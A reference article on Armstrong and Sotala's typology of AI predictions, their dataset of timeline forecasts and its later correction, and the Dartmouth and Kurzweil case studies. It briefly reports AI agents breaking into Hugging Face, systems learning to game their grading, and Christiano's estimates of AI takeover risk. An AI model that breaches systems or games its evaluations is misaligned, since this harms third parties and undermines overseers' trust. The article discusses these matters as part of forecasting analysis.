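# Armstrong and Sotala's typology of AI predictions

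## What are the four types of AI prediction, and why are they kept apart from methods?

Armstrong and Sotala's typology sorts claims about the future of artificial intelligence into four classes by their content: timelines and outcome predictions, scenarios, plans, and "issues and metastatements", which covers claims about obstacles to AI and about the field as a whole. A separate list covers the methods people use to arrive at such claims. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, set out both lists in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used "AI" to mean human-level AI, a machine with cognitive performance comparable to a human's.

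That paper appeared in a conference volume from the University of West Bohemia and dealt mainly with dates. Armstrong, Sotala and a third author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then applied the same lists to five well-known forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Armstrong posted the case studies on the online forum LessWrong in March 2013, explaining in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013) that tight deadlines had kept them from asking for comments before they submitted the paper. The journal version came out online on 25 April 2014, in a special issue that grew out of an Oxford conference held in December 2012. The issue's editor, Müller, reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that the conference accepted 11 of 39 submissions after double-blind review.

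### What counts as a prediction

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains our expectation of the future, which is broader than the usual notion of a statement that some event will happen by some date. Conditional claims count, because anyone who accepts "if A, then B" stops expecting a future with A but without B. Claims of impossibility also count. Someone who believes in the conservation of energy, for example, doesn't expect anyone to build a perpetual motion machine. Both papers open their taxonomy with a Boeing engineer's remark that there would never be a bigger plane than the Boeing 247, which held ten people. The remark has no date or condition, and a single larger plane was enough to refute it.

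In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues tightened the definition, referring to the philosopher Karl Popper, and counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. They treat this definition as similar to the earlier one, but the two differ slightly because a statement can change what people expect even if no single observation would refute it. Statements about risk are like this, including one discussed below.

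### The four types

Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for particular milestones. The papers' examples are Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000, and John Storrs Hall's 2011 prediction that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. The introduction gives Turing's estimate as a 30% pass rate by 2000, while the list of types says only "pass". The difference matters because a program that fooled three judges in ten would satisfy the first version but arguably not the second.

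A scenario is a claim that if certain conditions hold, a particular kind of outcome will follow. The example is the economist Robin Hanson's claim that if someone builds a human-level AI that costs little to run and is easy to copy, ordinary humans will face mass unemployment.

A plan is a narrower conditional claim, that anyone who follows a given course of action will reach a given goal. The papers' example comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, where the claim is that researchers will end up with an AI if they scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer.

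The category of issues and metastatements covers problems with some or all approaches to AI, impossibility results, and general claims about the field. Armstrong and Sotala include the physicist David Deutsch's 2012 argument that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. They also include the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AIs in general will show certain potentially dangerous behaviours.

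The table lists, for each type, what would refute a claim and when anyone could tell. Neither paper gives this breakdown, so the analysis is this reference's own. The fourth type has two rows because its members fail in different ways.

| Type | What would refute it | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The date passes without the milestone | On the date, or sooner if the milestone comes early |
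| Scenario | The condition holds and the outcome does not follow | Once the condition holds and the outcome has had time to appear; never, if the condition never occurs |
| Plan | Someone carries out the plan and misses the goal | When a full attempt ends; never, if nobody makes one |
| Issue or impossibility claim | Someone succeeds without the supposedly necessary ingredient, or does the supposedly impossible thing | Whenever a counterexample turns up; waiting alone never confirms it |
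| Metastatement about AIs as a class | Enough AIs of the relevant kind lack the predicted trait | After such AIs exist; there may be no deadline |

Hall's claim could be checked in 2021, but Hanson's may never be testable. If the first human-level AIs turn out to be expensive to run, full employment is no evidence against Hanson, because his condition has not been met. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, but a forecaster deserves no credit for that. A working AI built without any new epistemology would refute Deutsch's claim, while another thirty years without AI would fit a dozen rival explanations as well as it fits his.

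### The six methods

A prediction's type determines what would prove it wrong, but how much to believe it beforehand depends on the method used to reach it. If three people predict human-level AI in 2040, one by extending a trend in computing power, one by working out what research remains, and one on a hunch, they have made the same timeline prediction. The same event would prove all three wrong, yet nobody would give them equal weight in advance. Armstrong and colleagues hold that both type and method make a large difference to how predictions perform. If the two were combined in a single list, it would be impossible to tell whether a bad record came from forecasting dates or from relying on hunches.

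Armstrong and Sotala list six prediction methods. A causal model predicts an outcome from its causes. In physics, for example, momentum, energy and charge determine a final state, and different starting facts would lead to a different one. Outside the hard sciences, people seldom understand the causes well enough to do this. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view groups a case with others that supposedly follow the same trend. For example, a predictor might group AI with transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity, which have all grown exponentially, and conclude that AI will too. Armstrong and Sotala warn that predictors often make such groupings without saying so and rarely defend them. Philosophical arguments range from flat declarations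 that AI is impossible to careful accounts of the problems a builder would have to solve first.

The last two entries are expert and non-expert judgement. Expert judgement fills the gaps in an argument that is not logically complete, and Armstrong and Sotala think it may sometimes be the best tool. In 2012 they called it "expert authority" and stressed the predictor's status; the later name puts more emphasis on what the predictor might have learned from years of work in the field. Non-expert judgement covers journalists and authors, as well as experts who speak outside their own domain. They write that chief executives, historians and physicists will generally do no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

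Most predictions draw on several of these at once, and the part that rests on judgement is often hard to notice. Armstrong and colleagues describe an expert who expects AI when computers reach a certain capacity and uses Moore's law to work out the year. Moore's law gives only the year in which computers reach that capacity. The prediction also depends on the expert's judgement that this capacity is enough for AI, even though the date appears to come from a trend.

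Armstrong and Sotala's fullest example is the "Law of Time and Chaos", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil put forward in 1999. Kurzweil takes the outside view by grouping biological evolution, technological development and computing into one category. He then builds a causal model on that grouping to predict the time to the "Singularity", his term for a point of runaway technological change. Moore's law, a non-causal model, is a key input. Armstrong and Sotala write that the whole argument rests mainly on Kurzweil's expertise.

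Later in the same paper, they seem to take this back. In the case study on Kurzweil, they describe his closely related "Law of Accelerating Returns" as resting on non-expert opinion, since he is an expert on computers and not a cosmologist or an evolutionary biologist. The two passages are compatible only if one asks which expertise each part of the argument needs, rather than whether Kurzweil is an expert. If the law is limited to a trend in computing, it falls close to his own field, and they treat that version with much more respect. Separating the methods helps most here, because it lets a reader reject one part of a forecast and keep another.

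### Two claims from 2026

Neither of the following claims existed when the authors drew up their lists, and both are harder to place than the papers' own examples.

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. As a prediction, this is a plan, because it says OpenAI will have the system by that month if it carries out its programme. The date also makes it a timeline prediction. OpenAI also undertakes to slow or stop development wherever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and it had already paused some training in the summer, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If OpenAI has no automated researcher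 by March 2028 because it stopped for safety, the timeline prediction has failed but the plan remains untested. If it continued throughout and still has no such system, both have failed.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set an interim goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. The intern would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reports that it met this goal. Predictions about AI usually lack this sort of interim feedback, but OpenAI both defined the milestone and measured it, and it describes the full researcher much more loosely than the intern.

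The method is mainly expert judgement, accompanied by trend data. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents' success rates had generally risen from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. None of these figures yields the March 2028 date. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many bottlenecks. It has continued to track them, and its follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where the agents' performance remains uneven.

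Paul Christiano made the other claim. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The lectures took place on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, 2026, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*), so the three years end in November 2029.

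This looks like a timeline prediction because it has a date and a milestone. The milestone is fairly clear. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. But the claim is about "high risk", so it may still have been right if no takeover has happened by November 2029, just as a surgeon can be right that an operation is dangerous even if the patient survives.

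Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and he hopes the real figure is lower because he hopes governments will slow development. That condition turns the timeline prediction into a scenario. The number is also hard to score. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not; lower is better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way, so one outcome cannot count for or against it. Christiano's shorter-range forecast is more testable because its score depends on the outcome. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if no takeover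 happens and 0.81 if one does. A year without a takeover would fit a 1% forecast even better, but it would hardly distinguish between the two.

Christiano's method is again expert judgement, supported by some causal reasoning and a trend. Field reports his reasoning that training rewards a high score on the task rather than real help, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. The trend is what Christiano called the "extremely alarming" trajectory of the past three to six months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that Christiano was also moved by hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. No model derives his coin-flip estimate from this evidence. The estimate also depends on how fast companies and governments let development run, so part of it lies outside Christiano's expertise,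 much as evolution lay outside Kurzweil's.

### Where the types run together

The four types are not all on the same level. Both papers define a plan as a specific kind of conditional prediction, so plans are a subclass of conditionals, as scenarios are. A plan is distinguished by having the actor's own goal as its outcome. Human action in the condition is not enough to make a prediction a plan, because somebody also has to build the cheap, copyable AI in Hanson's scenario. The actor's goal is a reasonable ground for keeping plans separate, since people can choose to test a plan and plans have an obvious set of precedents. A commenter on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 1* pointed to such precedents for the 1956 Dartmouth conference proposal, which the authors had classified as a plan. The commenter objected that its stated scope, effort and schedule made it more like an industrial project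 estimate than a typical prediction, and that it belonged with other ambitious scientific and industrial projects. The proposal allowed two months, so it was also a plan with a date, like OpenAI's, but the authors labelled it only as a plan.

The fourth type is the least tidy. Deutsch's claim is about a missing ingredient and Omohundro's is about the behaviour of machines that already work, and they have little in common except that neither fits the other types. Both can also be restated as conditionals. "No AI without a new epistemology" means that if someone builds an AI, a new epistemology will have come first. "AIs in general will have these drives" means that if someone builds an AI of the usual sort, it will have them. The typology therefore sorts claims by what the predictor mainly wants to assert rather than by logical form, and a single text may assert several things. Two of the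 five case studies carry a double label. John Searle's Chinese room argument, about whether a program can understand anything, is both an issue or metastatement and a scenario, and Kurzweil's book contains both timelines and scenarios. Some claims are also hard to place. "Machines will one day outthink us", with no date and no condition, is an outcome prediction going by the type's name, but the type's definition covers only dates.

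Armstrong and Sotala concede much of this, writing that overlap is inevitable and that the division is "natural enough" for their purposes. In 2012 they add that a schema is meant to clarify the analysis, not to force every prediction into a box, and that others are free to adapt or discard theirs. The 2014 version keeps the point about boxes in a footnote to its list of methods, which it does not present as definitive.

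That reply is fair when reading a single forecast. Calling Christiano's statement half timeline and half scenario does no harm, and the scenario half accounts for its condition. The reply is weaker when the labels are used as data, because anyone counting predictions by category has to put each one in a single category. Armstrong and Sotala did count predictions, and in doing so they compared experts with non-experts, a distinction based on who made a prediction that reveals little about how they made it.

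## What did the database of timeline predictions show, and what survived correction?

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it by searching the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The results concern only the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. One of the main results, that experts' dates look just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet column. The other findings depend on that column to different degrees.

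### From statements to dates

Some predictors gave a range of dates, some gave a year with a probability, and some wrote about machines well above or slightly below human level. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance. For a group of experts, he used the median member's date. When a predictor dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong left the date unchanged because the list held about as many predictions of one as of the other.

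Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, quotes one that shows how the rule works. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. That range runs from 1973 to 1978, with a midpoint of 1975.5, so the rule gives 1975.

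Deadlines are harder to convert. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The rule gives 1970 if that is a range and 1980 if it is an end-date. Armstrong settled such cases by reading extracts from the originals. AI Impacts, a research group on AI forecasting, describes a later edition of the database in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It notes that, in an extreme case, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be converted to dates fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same.

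### Why Armstrong and Sotala expected little of the experts

Before examining the predicted dates, Armstrong and Sotala asked whether anyone could be good at making such predictions. They relied on the psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 work on expert performance, which attributes most of the difference between good and bad expert judgement to the task. His list of task features, reworded here, has ten pairs.

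| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what is in front of them | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
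| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Predicting when AI will arrive falls clearly on the left only in the row about errors, since everyone expects some. A few rows are hard to apply because a forecast about human-level AI might concern a thing or a behaviour. Armstrong and Sotala put most weight on feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can adjust. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait 25 years to find out whether they were right, which is too long to learn much from the result.

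Experts can improve their predictions by breaking the problem into parts, making interim predictions, or putting their criteria into a simple formula, which often outperforms the expert who supplied the criteria. A surprising number of the predictors had done none of these things. The argument doesn't rely on data about AI, so errors in the database can't affect it. It also gives no reason to expect predicted dates to be too early rather than too late.

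### The results

The predicted dates were as scattered as the theory suggested. Seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and colleagues report that the rest had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 26 years. Two predictions were often fifty years apart, in which case at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two pieces of folklore. One is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but late enough that a failed prediction won't embarrass them in mid-career. Of the 62 predictions classified as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, for example, guessing in 1962 that AI would arrive in 1978, 16 years later, and in 1970 that it would arrive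 in about 1994, 24 years later.

The other is the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007 and named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and the number of years they expected to wait. If the law held, older people would predict shorter waits, so the correlation would be strongly negative.

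Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their predicted waiting times for AI followed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought recent predictors were probably repeating old mistakes. But no human-level AI existed in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, whatever its method, and the database held no successes for comparison. The comparison is really between older and newer forecasts, and in that form it holds up fairly well. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 place AI about equally far ahead, apart from six very early ones that were unusually optimistic.

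### The misread column

Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had eight columns for how each predictor reached the date, covering the six methods, "restatement" and "unclear". The "expert authority" column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala, who had coded the data, agreed that the paper must have used this column to separate experts from non-experts.

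Grace understood the "expert" label to cover experts who gave a date without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore counted as a "non-expert". Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions using different methods. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, counted as non-experts, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Grace found about ten obviously dubious entries among the 95, and thirty that were dubious for other reasons.

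The paper compared unexplained expert judgement with all the other prediction methods and found that it produces much the same dates. Grace doubts that this means much, because whether Kurzweil mentions hardware trends on a given occasion hardly changes the date he predicts.

Armstrong responded with a recount that used the four groups AI Impacts had drawn up: researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim directly at human-level AI; other AI researchers; futurists; and everyone else.

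| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. That reading is generous for the other AI researchers, since nearly as many of them put AI more than 75 years away. The window is also five years wider than the original, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier 34% and 39%.

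Predictions differ between groups. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts took the first year in which each statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The median was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers and 2101 for six "others". Six people are too few to say much about laymen, but the medians for the two groups of specialists are 18 years apart. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that some groups may have more information, or that the differences may come from bias, for instance if people who expect AI soon are the ones who choose to work on it.

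Sotala, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a reply with the same title as Grace's post, accepted the correction and noted that she could make it only because the data were public. He denied that it overturned the wider conclusion that experts predict AI badly, because experts still disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and the psychology of expertise still suggests that skill at this task would be very hard to acquire. He seems right. The original scatter of "expert" dates came from the wrong column, but the 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers also supports the claim that experts disagree. The 26-year spread of the whole set and the share of all predictions falling 16 to 25 years ahead (34 of 95) did not depend on that column. But the database no longer offers any evidence that expertise makes no difference.

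The 2014 paper probably needs the same correction. It gives standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, and finds no evidence that the two differ. These figures appear to be based on the same split, since the paper uses the same data file and refers readers to the 2012 paper for its method. However, neither Grace nor Sotala mentions the 2014 figures.

### Whose predictions they were

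The 95 entries also contained fewer than 95 distinct predictions. AI Impacts removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to concern general AI. It then added a few predictions that the search had missed, which brought the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme dates, rose from 2040 to 2046.

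Muehlhauser then sorted the 65 by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These make up about 70% of the collection. Muehlhauser lists another 29 as "other", but that would bring the total to 75. The correct number is probably 19, which fits both the total of 65 and the percentage.

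MIRI, which commissioned the search for predictions, had also created LessWrong, the site where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from other circles, such as the machine learning community, might have found a fairly different set. Surveys also suggest selection bias. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, though only about half of the comparisons showed a clear gap. People may be more likely to volunteer a date when they have something exciting to announce. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, ten to twenty years after the database's median.

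At least one entry may not record what the predictor thought. Minsky vehemently denied the three-to-eight-year forecast when he saw it in Darrach's article, and later said in an interview that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, another researcher Darrach had visited, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser cannot establish what Minsky believed in 1970, but he sees many reasons to doubt the reporting. The 2012 and 2014 papers both cite the article for their example of someone who thought AI was imminent. Since Darrach's name is in the "expert authority" column, the disputed figure has probably counted as an expert's failed prediction.

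### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala have another reason to distrust predicted dates for AI. They distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning enough money and hard work, from goals that need "insight", meaning an unexpected new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Managers can often estimate how long other people's projects will take, video games come out late but seldom absurdly late, and Moore's law is steady because it averages the work of many engineers. People who use computing power to predict when AI will arrive assume that only grind remains, often without defending the assumption.

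Their main example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859 (both papers give the year as 1885). They asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. If AI is about as hard, timeline predictions need much larger error bars. In 2012 they would say only that the problem's age was a hint that a solution was not close.

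On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

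Hardly anyone expected it. In August, after Claude proved a related but weaker result, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had described the Riemann hypothesis as no closer to a solution. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. So Armstrong and Sotala were right that insight is hard to predict. The forecasters expected the result too late, which is the opposite of the early AI pioneers' mistake.

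The distinction between grind and insight holds up less well. Armstrong and colleagues describe insight problems as ones that hard work alone cannot solve, and Tao had said in March that a proof would need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Whether Alpöge's proof contains such an idea is still unclear. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relates his account of steering the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and of a crucial suggestion from Claude late in the argument. That sounds like insight, but his attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and mathematicians cannot yet say what they will learn from it. If AI systems can turn computing power into ideas,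 a field that needs ideas may advance with its budget, as it would with grind. A footnote in the 2014 paper allows for something like this by calling the distinction one of degree.

This may not apply directly to human-level AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and a proof-checker can verify a proof of it, but Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that nobody knows which insights AI requires. A system that is good at finding proofs may help less when nobody can specify what it should find. Their other example in 2012 was P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in September 2026, when a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) asked why nobody should expect a proof soon.

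### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years.

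Todd's comparison ranks groups by how their predictions turned out, which the database could not do, and experts did modestly better. Most of the questions, though, were about benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, and forecasters soon learn how they did on such questions. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Researchers' dates for human-level AI have moved closer too. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites a 2023 survey, published in 2025, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. That 13-year shift is half the standard deviation of the whole 2012 database. The question set a high bar, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines doing every task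 better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave much later dates when asked about the full automation of labour. The answers also predate all the progress that Todd scored.

### Was 2030 a good guess?

The database's median prediction of 2030 no longer looks out of line with survey medians of 2047 and 2060. A group's median can be far more accurate than its members' individual predictions. If the 95 predictors had made independent errors, centred on the true date and with a standard deviation of 26 years, the standard error of their median would be roughly 1.25 × 26 / √95, or a little over three years. But most of the predictors came from a few overlapping circles, so their errors were hardly independent, and taking a median doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

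The figure also includes 15 predictions that had already failed, which were necessarily the 15 earliest dates on the list. An estimate made in 2012 of when AI would arrive should have excluded them, and the median of the remaining 80 would almost certainly have been later. AI Impacts interpreted the statements itself and found a median of 2037 for the whole edited set and 2042 for predictions made since 2000.

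Still, the AGI researchers and futurists who made the sample so unrepresentative also gave the nearest dates, with medians since the turn of the century of 2033 and about 2030, respectively. If human-level AI does arrive around then, they will have been more accurate than the broader surveys, but a single arrival date won't show whether they knew something or were lucky. The scatter in the predictions was no reason to prefer late dates to early ones. One standard deviation either side of 2030 runs from 2004 to 2056, so a reader who took the paper's advice to widen the error bars had no reason to rule out the 2020s.

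## How did the Dartmouth plan and Kurzweil's forecasts hold up?

Armstrong and colleagues think people should judge an old forecast by what a well-informed person could have known at the time, ignoring what happened afterwards. Once people know the outcome, they tend to think it was obvious and to misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. For the same reason, the authors go by what a forecaster originally wrote and ignore later clarifications. By this standard a forecast can be reasonable and still wrong, which is how they judge the 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College.

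### Why the Dartmouth plan looked reliable

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months of 1956 studying "artificial intelligence", a term the project introduced. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. Their starting conjecture was that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

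These were the best experts available in 1955. Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Minsky had worked extensively with neural nets. They knew from experience what computers could and couldn't do, and experts tend to judge better with such feedback. They had also divided the problem into parts. They knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, that informal language differed from formal language, and that a machine would have to cope with randomness and unreliable components.

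Armstrong and colleagues try to reconstruct why the Dartmouth organisers were so confident, and admit that this is partly guesswork. The organisers were used to solving complex problems by building a simple model and then elaborating it, an approach that would work for intelligence if it was that kind of problem. They also seem to have assumed that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think that parsing English would be harder. Researchers later found that abstract reasoning needs little computation, while perception and movement need an enormous amount, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. Anyone who expected intelligence from a machine like the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes), also had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

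A critic in 1955 could have objected that philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and that the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. But Armstrong and colleagues think nobody then had solid grounds for calling the tasks unfeasible. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* thought the paper should have given more weight to the hardware gap, and cited Hans Moravec's estimate that simulating human behaviour would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec made that estimate in 1997, so the hindsight rule excludes it.

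### Was the plan as wrong as the authors say?

Armstrong and colleagues say that all the Dartmouth tasks proved much harder than the Dartmouth organisers had claimed, and that nobody had completed them by 2014. They conclude, "Rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong". They contrast the organisers with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider with much weaker credentials whose criticisms of AI held up better.

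But the organisers claimed only that a well-chosen team could make "a significant advance" in "one or more of these problems" over a summer, so progress on one of the four would have been enough. Showing that this claim failed would require reviewing the group's work that summer and finding no significant advance, which Armstrong and colleagues do not attempt. They credit the meeting with naming the field and starting research in many of its subfields. That is a lot for two months, but it is not a result about language or abstraction, and the organisers did not define "significant". The case study shows that the tasks were far bigger than the organisers seem to have thought, which is a weaker criticism than saying their prediction failed. Armstrong and colleagues also say that the proposal needed more humility and more qualifiers, although the organisers did qualify their claim with "one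 or more" and called their central idea a conjecture.

The commenter who wanted to treat the proposal as a project estimate suggested comparing it with the Manhattan Project, controlled nuclear fusion and the failed Fifth Generation computer project. The commenter excluded the Moon landing because they saw it as scaling up known methods. They added that most estimators fit the work to the deadline and budget when they should start from its scope and risks, so a low chance of success was predictable. Anyone could have made that last point in 1955, since two months is about the length of a university summer and the research was unlikely to need exactly that long. The comparisons are less useful because the Fifth Generation project began decades later and the Manhattan Project, which people did know about in 1955, was a spectacular success.

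The conjecture that machines can simulate intelligence had no deadline, and it has held up much better than the schedule. The 2014 remark that the tasks were still undone is now out of date. Language models converse well enough that people often can't tell them from humans, as the experiments described below show. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the clearest examples of a problem reserved for humans. Self-improvement is only partly achieved, because OpenAI's agents carry out well-defined research tasks on AI itself but people still direct them. Abstraction is harder to score, but it's hard to see how a system could contribute to such a proof without it.

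The organisers expected to succeed by describing intelligence precisely, and that expectation has held up less well. Language models learned from vast quantities of text, without anyone first writing down how conversation works. Armstrong and colleagues' main lesson from Dartmouth was that people who can formally model part of a concept wrongly assume they can model all of it. The success of machines that learn is consistent with that lesson, since their builders did not need a complete formal model.

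### Kurzweil's law and Moore's law

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based them on his Law of Accelerating Returns, which puts evolution, technology and computing on one accelerating curve. Armstrong and colleagues test this law with a method Armstrong had introduced in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. They imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still have held. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency*, a model fails if its inputs could easily have stayed the same while the event it predicts changed, or if the event could have stayed the same while the inputs changed enough to alter the prediction.

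Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's law is almost certainly wrong, and they treat it as a literary device. If a meteor impact had delayed complex life by 200 million years, the early points on his curve would have moved, and the curve would predict different dates for what comes next. Yet engineers, once they appeared, would have had no reason to improve computers any faster or more slowly. Changes in the sun's output or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have had the same effect. So could a different human history, such as one in which the ancient Greeks started a small industrial revolution or a second, deadlier Black Death brought Europe down before the Renaissance. Defending the law would mean rejecting much of what scientists believe about planets, evolution and societies, and Kurzweil is not an expert on any of these.

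Moore's law does much better. It is hard to think of a plausible history in which technological civilisation survived the past fifty years but computing did not grow exponentially. The trend has continued through changes in the underlying technology, so removing any one invention would probably not have stopped it. The check did reveal that the law may assume a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

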